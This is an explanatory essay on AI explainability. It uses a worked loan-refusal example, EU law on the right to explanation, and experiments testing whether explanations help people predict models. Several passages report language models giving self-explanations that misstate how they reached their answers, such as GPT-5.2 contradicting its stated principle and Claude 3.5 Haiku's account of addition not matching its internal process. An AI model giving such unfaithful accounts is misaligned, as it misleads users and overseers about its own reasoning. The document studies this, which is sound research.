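| Ana | Why the model refused her, and what would have helped | She has a missed payment and an income of 32. The model would have approved her with no missed payment, or with an income of 40 |
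| A developer | Whether the program worked as designed | The version in use calculated 32 − 10 = 22, and the threshold was 30 |
| An auditor | Whether the bank had good grounds for using these data in this way | The whole formula, the source of the missed-payment record, and the old loans from which the model learned the deduction |

The answers differ a good deal, but they are all true. The auditor should hear about guarantors, even though having one would not have changed this decision, because the auditor is also checking how the model treats other people. Ana doesn't need to hear about the old loans unless she wants to challenge the deduction. "The model refuses people who have missed a payment" is shorter than any of the answers in the table, but it is false, so it should not be given to any of the three readers.

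This reading is incomplete, because a true answer can still mislead. If the bank told Ana only how she differs from Cara, she would probably think, wrongly, that the model would have refused her even without the missed payment. Kim's test would detect this mistake, because it checks whether the audience can answer questions about what the model would do with different facts, and not only whether the explanation is accurate. So the bank needs an answer that is true and won't lead Ana to a false conclusion about something that matters to her.

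The readers also differ in the kind of question they ask. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, develops this idea with a list of roles that Tomsett and colleagues had illustrated with a system for assessing loan risk:

- Operators, such as bank tellers, enter the data and receive the output.
- Executors, such as back-office staff, use the output to make decisions.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions are about, such as Ana.
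- Data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model.
- Creators develop and maintain the system.
- Examiners audit it or check that it complies with the law.

Zednik matches these roles with four questions from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science: what a program does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the machine this happens. A teller needs to know what sort of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to understand how it works well enough to change it. In the loan example, Ana asks a "why" question, and an engineer who suspects a faulty memory chip asks a "where" question.

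Miller's definition directly fits only the "why" questions, so it covers just some of what these people need. The pipeline that Carvalho and colleagues describe also leaves out data-subjects. Someone who defaulted ten years ago may never have applied under the present model, so there may be no prediction to explain to them. Yet their record helped to set the deduction that led to Ana's loan being refused.

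Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a system is opaque only to particular people, those who don't know the things that would explain it. On this view, even the one-line loan formula is opaque to Ana until the bank shows it to her. A developer can know every parameter of a large network and still find it opaque, because the parameters may not be the things that would explain it.

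### The two surveys compared

Another survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), defines an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The definition includes the audience but doesn't state that the details must be true. Gilpin and colleagues and Carvalho and colleagues both call for accuracy elsewhere in their surveys, but they give the audience different roles.

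| | Gilpin and colleagues | Carvalho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an explanation | No single definition, but an emphasis on "why" and "why should" questions | "The answer to a why-question", from Miller |
| Stopping point | When one can no longer keep asking why | No rule, but the audience should understand the reasoning |
| Role of the audience | Limits how complex a description can be and which words it can use | Helps to decide which explanation is best |
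| Interpretability and explainability | Different | Interchangeable |

Gilpin and colleagues count every explainable model as interpretable, but not the reverse. Explainability also requires completeness, which includes being able to defend the system's actions, answer questions about them and stand up to an audit. By this standard, a short rule about missed payments might make the loan model more interpretable without making it explainable. Carvalho and colleagues use both words for understandability in general and exclude such a rule by requiring fidelity. "Interpretable" therefore may not mean the same thing in the two surveys.

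### The law as an audience

Courts and regulators need explanations too, and they decide what companies must tell everyone else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

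A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled that it had not told her enough, but another court then had to work out what exactly to order. That court's expert wanted the agency to disclose

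- the data about CK that it had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value it gave her for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that someone in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The Court added that one way to meet the requirement could be to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, but it did not demand this in every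 case.

If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU did not allow Austria to have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

The ruling fits the above reading of Carvalho and colleagues. The words "actually applied" rule out an account, however clear, of a procedure that the company didn't follow, and the demand for concise and intelligible information means that the account must suit its reader. If Ana's bank were in the EU, it could meet much of the requirement by giving her the answer suggested in the table of readers and adding a sentence on how the model combines her data. The model's one-line formula might even be clear enough to include, though a network's weights would not be.

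Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision involving a high-risk AI system has a separate right to ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act.

It is less clear when lenders' customers can use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that weren't postponed apply from 2 August 2026. On this timetable, Article 86 already applies. But the postponed sections contain the rules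 for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. In any case, the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR first.

### Whether the definition is too broad

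Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that "an answer to a why-question" is too broad to define what a right to explanation entitles people to. "Because an opaque algorithm made the decision" is an answer of a sort, but for most purposes it explains nothing.

She proposes that an explanation should identify factors that made a difference to the decision, in a way that serves the inquirer's goals. People may want to protect their own interests, judge whether a decision was fair, or find out whether a system harms society. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long-term loan history. An applicant who wants to do better next time can start building one. Someone judging fairness also needs to know whether loan history counts because it indicates responsible borrowing or only because it goes with being well off.

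Taylor's objection succeeds against the definition as Carvalho and colleagues state it, but Bromberger's conditions for a correct answer would exclude her example. An opaque algorithm can approve people as well as refuse them, so its opacity doesn't imply that it refused Ana. But the conditions don't settle what the bank owes Ana. "Because her score is 22" meets all of them and is nearly useless. To choose a better answer, we have to know what the right is for. Considering the right's purpose is also better than simply suiting the audience, because what people prefer can differ from what they are owed. Ana might prefer a soothing letter to one that helps her contest the decision.

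Taylor then doubts that companies can meet her own standard. With opaque systems, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference. An automated system has no reasons of its own, and a general right to explanation would require more openness from banks than anyone expected of human bank managers. She therefore suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich.

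Taylor's doubt about finding what made the difference is weaker for lending than for some other uses. However complicated a credit model is, anyone who can rerun it can change an entry and see whether the decision changes, though they may not find every factor this way. Her point about reasons is stronger, because only the people at the bank can justify counting a missed payment, and she expects many companies to keep their reasons to themselves.

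Checking outcomes has clear advantages for an auditor, who could discover that a model refuses pensioners unusually often without having to understand the model's parameters. It does less for individuals, and Taylor concedes that how well it would protect their autonomy is unclear. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, figures on how the model treats different groups would not reveal the error.

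## Testing whether an explanation lets people predict the model

Researchers can turn Kim's grasp-ability test into an experiment. They explain one of a model's predictions to someone, change the input, ask what the model will do now, and then run the model to check. The question is about a prediction the model has not yet made, so a right answer suggests that the person has learned something that holds beyond the case explained. Gilpin and colleagues' measure of completeness works on the same principle, since it depends on how many situations an explanation lets people anticipate.

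Suppose we tell three readers that the model refused Ana, give each a different explanation, and ask them to predict the model's decision on four altered versions of her file. The table lists what each reader can conclude, with "open" where the explanation isn't enough to predict the decision.

| Change to Ana's file | What the model does | "Because of the missed payment" | "Because of an income of 32 and a missed payment, whatever else is on the file" | The formula and threshold |
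|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | Approves (32) | Approve | Open | Approve |
| Raise income to 41 | Approves (31) | Open | Open | Approve |
| Add a guarantor | Refuses (27) | Open | Refuse | Refuse |
| Add a guarantor and raise income to 35 | Approves (30) | Open | Open | Approve |

The second explanation is Ana's sufficient reason. It implies that a guarantor wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't apply to any file with a different income or a clean record.

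How well readers predict the model depends heavily on what they do with the open cases. A careful reader of "Because of the missed payment" makes one prediction, which is right. A reader who takes it as the model's whole rule adds a prediction of refusal for each of the last three rows. Only the one about the guarantor is right, so that reader gets two out of four.

People can also guess correctly with no explanation at all, so researchers need a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison in two phases:

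ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is whoever makes the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's output for it, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. If ŷ₂ matches the model's real output more often than ŷ₁ does, the explanation has helped. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

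normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A reader with no explanation who expects the model to refuse Ana every time gets one file in four right. A reader who takes the missed payment as the whole rule gets two right, a normalised gain of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. A reader with the formula gets all four right, a gain of 1. A reader who has the sufficient reason, and expects a refusal in any case it doesn't settle, still gets only one right, so the gain is zero. The sufficient reason is exactly true, but it only lets the reader predict a refusal they would have guessed anyway.

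These scores also depend on the files we choose, just as a proxy's fidelity does.

### Early experiments on "why" and "why not"

In 2009 Lim, Dey and Avrahami had people learn how an automatic system behaved. Some participants received explanations of why it had done something, some of why it had not done something else, and some received no explanation. According to Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), "why not" explanations gave people some understanding of the system's rules compared with no explanation, but only those given "why" explanations did consistently better on several measures, including how well they felt they understood the system. Kuhl and colleagues consider the experiment too small for strong conclusions and note that participants could study only examples the researchers had picked.

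Later experiments haven't shown that one kind of explanation is clearly better. Kuhl and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which counterfactual explanations helped people identify which features mattered to an imaginary system for advising diabetes patients. In a 2022 experiment, people predicted and diagnosed a system's behaviour about equally well whether they received counterfactual explanations or only descriptions, and they rated the two equally helpful. A 2019 experiment found that people took longer to answer counterfactual questions, which suggests that these questions take more mental effort.

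### Counterfactual explanations compared with causal ones

Several experiments have used SafeLimit, a fictional app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten. Kuhl and colleagues summarise an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants predicted the app's decisions more accurately when given counterfactual or causal explanations than when given none. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy only slightly more than causal ones, but participants found them more satisfying and trustworthy.

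Psychologists then compared the two kinds in four more experiments. In the first, 177 people saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. For example, some read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and others that she was under the limit because she had drunk few. They then predicted the app's decisions about 16 new people. Other groups did the same task with an app for judging whether chemicals were safe to handle. Its cases had the same values and logic as those in the alcohol task, but unfamiliar technical labels.

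Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but were no more accurate or confident when predicting with them. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

The low scores are unsurprising, because each explanation mentioned a single feature and gave no threshold, and the psychologists had chosen cases close to the legal limit. Ana would have similar trouble if the bank showed her 16 decisions with comments such as "because his income was low". She could learn which features matter, but not that an applicant needs a score of 30. Every participant received one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment also can't show how much more either kind helped than no explanation.

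In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. But counterfactual explanations did better on only eight of the 16 cases, while causal ones did better on six and the other two showed little difference. Counterfactual explanations helped more when it was safe to drive or handle the chemical, and causal ones helped more when it wasn't.

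In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app's decisions and explanations were all wrong. Participants now did worse with alcohol than with chemicals, the reverse of the earlier result, presumably because they had firm ideas about drinking and followed them instead of the app. Some of the earlier success with alcohol may therefore have come from what people already knew rather than from the explanations. Likewise, someone who assumes that banks dislike missed payments could predict many of the loan model's decisions without reading Ana's letter.

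Kuhl and colleagues tried to rule out prior knowledge by using an invented task, the Alien Zoo. Participants looked after a pack of creatures called shubs and chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed them. A machine-learning model predicted from each diet how fast the pack would grow or shrink. After every two rounds, participants saw a summary of their choices. Half were also meant to see counterfactual explanations, which showed a diet that would have given a better result.

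The researchers recruited 45 people for each of two experiments. In the first, growth depended on a combination of three plants. People without explanations learned so little that the researchers made the second experiment easier by making growth depend on only two plants. Overall, participants with counterfactual explanations performed better and found their feedback more usable.

The Alien Zoo supports a narrower claim than the SafeLimit experiments. It compares counterfactual explanations with no explanation, so it doesn't show that they are better than causal explanations. Participants also chose diets instead of stating what the model would predict, so they could have done well by copying the better diets they saw. Similarly, Ana could follow the bank's advice to earn £40,000 and get her loan without knowing that a missed payment subtracts ten points.

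### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

The first SafeLimit comparison would have looked like a success for counterfactual explanations if the psychologists had collected only helpfulness ratings. Kuhl and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found no correlation between how understandable people thought a system was and any objective measure of their performance. This fits Chromik and colleagues' experiment, in which lenders felt they understood the model and then answered most questions about it incorrectly.

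Satisfaction still matters to a bank, since customers may ignore a letter they dislike. But an explanation that raises people's trust in the model without helping them predict it gives them no better idea of when to trust it.

### When language models explain their own answers

A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer in ordinary sentences, but the explanation is another output of the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether such explanations let people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. They trace the idea to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, and claim to be the first to apply it to free-form explanations in natural language.

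In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect the model to say that pork belly is hard to find there too. When the researchers asked, it said that pork belly isn't hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false impression of the model.

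Chen and colleagues measure two things. Let C be the set of new questions to which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = share of the questions in C that the model answers as the reader expects

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

An explanation can have high precision even if it settles few questions. "Because of the missed payment", read carefully, settles the model's decision on only one of the four altered files in Ana's case, but its precision is 100%. Generality is higher when an explanation settles a wider variety of questions.

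The study used language models to write up to ten new questions for each explanation, then had three people judge what answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards, although reasoning written first might be expected to be a better guide because the model can use it in producing the answer.

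To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers also made the models justify answers they hadn't chosen. Precision then fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), though raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388). They infer that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more informative about the model. Helpfulness ratings and accuracy diverged in the same way in the SafeLimit experiments.

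Their precision figures have no baseline, though. A reader who knows the right answers might predict many of GPT-4's answers without the explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the 80% is due to them.

The test is also harder to apply when the output is a passage of text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the exact wording. An explanation can still be useful if it narrows down the possible outputs.

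### People predicting GPT-4, with and without its explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline, which is how well people predict the model without an explanation. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups produced in different ways.

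| How the follow-up changed the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a variant | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a variant | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a variant | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed something the question took for granted | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
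| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations led to about one more correct prediction in every fifty, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may reflect practice, since the explanations came in the second phase, but it is far larger than the gain in accuracy would justify. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but acknowledge that a study this small can't reliably detect small effects. The results show essentially no benefit for the variants written by language models.

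The volunteers' comments help explain the pattern. When the follow-up was close to the original question, many people predicted the same answer again, usually correctly. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

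Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the models could decline to predict while people always had to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model may therefore help a person much less.

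### Tests on later models

That caution applies to the largest of the recent experiments, in which Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models, rather than people, made all the predictions, and some of the five were among the 18 tested.

The tasks resemble the loan model's. The tested model read a short description of a person and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The researchers then found a similar person in the same dataset, with no more than two features changed, and asked the predictors what the model would answer for that person. Using real records kept the changes realistic, and allowing two differences let the researchers test whether an explanation captured how features combine. Ana's file with a guarantor and an income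 of 35 is this kind of test, because neither change alone would be enough.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains were 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Averaged across the models, this share was largest on a diabetes dataset (42.8%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that always knowing the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 77.8%. Its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

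For most of the models the researchers list separately, between 5% and 10% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the two smallest models, the figures were 13% and 15%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that one should avoid active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

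Despite this example, Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models hide their use of sensitive features. In an income-prediction task, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to sex, race or age made almost no difference. The researchers think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features.

A model can also write the changed input itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can alter an input so that its own prediction flips. The study treats a flip as only part of what a good explanation needs, and also examines whether the model changed the evidence that people had marked as relevant. A bank that used a language model to assess loans could run the same check. If the model's explanation was that Ana needed an income of £40,000, the bank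 could enter that income before sending her the letter and see whether the model approved the loan.

### Explanations for readers with different education

The SafeLimit experiments compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one, but they didn't compare readers with different levels of education. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models can suit an answer to a reader's education. Its roughly 13,400 why-questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, are about the world rather than a model's predictions, so the results don't show whether a model can explain its own predictions.

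The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer each question for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. In one experiment, people read answers to 400 of the questions without knowing the intended level, and judged which level each answer suited. They chose the intended level about half the time, compared with a third expected from guessing, and judged most answers to be at high-school level. The researchers also handpicked answers from the web for 40 questions, and people matched 79% of these to the intended level. In a second experiment, readers with different levels of education judged how well answers met their own needs, and on average found GPT-4's answers 20% less suitable than the handpicked ones.

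These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the three other models, which the researchers checked with automatic readability measures, were small. Newer models may do better. But if the bank asked a model to rewrite Ana's explanation in simpler words, it shouldn't assume that the result was simple. Joshi and colleagues also measured only how suitable the answers seemed. It would be useful to add a prediction test to check whether Ana could still correctly predict the result for an income of 41 after reading a simpler letter.

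### Predicting an output without knowing the reason

The prediction test is in some ways stricter than Bromberger's conditions for a correct answer. "Because her score is 22" meets those conditions, but it doesn't let a reader predict what any change to Ana's file would do. The test is too lenient in other ways, because people can predict a model correctly for the wrong reasons.

People can predict a model's answers using knowledge that doesn't come from its explanation, as the volunteers who repeated GPT-4's first answer did. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation removes most of this effect. But an explanation can also improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for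 GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. The researchers take this difference, which is consistent across the five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations produced around nine-tenths of the original gain, so most of the improvement came from information that another model could supply without access to the one it was explaining.

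An explanation can also cite a feature that merely correlates with the real reason. Suppose the clerks' red stickers still match the missed payments exactly, and the bank tells a reader that the model refuses people with a red sticker and an income below 40, unless a guarantor lowers that limit to 35. The reader will correctly predict the decision for every applicant with a sticker. The test exposes the mistake only if it includes a file with one feature but not the other, such as Ana's with the sticker removed and the missed payment left in. Mayne and colleagues use real records, so their test can't include such a file if the two features always occur together in the data.

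Even a test on every possible input can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same output. The bank's program could subtract ten points for a missed payment and compare the score with 30, or it could leave the score unchanged and require 40 from anyone with a missed payment. A reader who believed the wrong account would still predict the program's decision correctly on all 404 files. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know how the program works, but hardly to Ana.

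The same problem arises with Lindsey and colleagues' example of 36 + 59, where Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one but used separate paths for the rough size and the last digit. Someone who believed the model's account would correctly predict that it answers 95, and would do equally well on every other sum it gets right. A wrong answer might not reveal the difference either, because 85 could come from forgetting to carry the one or from a rough estimate that was ten too low. The researchers found the mismatch by examining the model's internal features, and no test of its outputs could have replaced that examination.

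Being able to predict a model also doesn't mean being able to judge it. Kuhl and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people could easily predict the outputs of a clear model with few features, but were no better at noticing when it had made a mistake. A clerk who knows the loan formula could correctly predict Ana's refusal without noticing that somebody had typed her income as 3.2 instead of 32.
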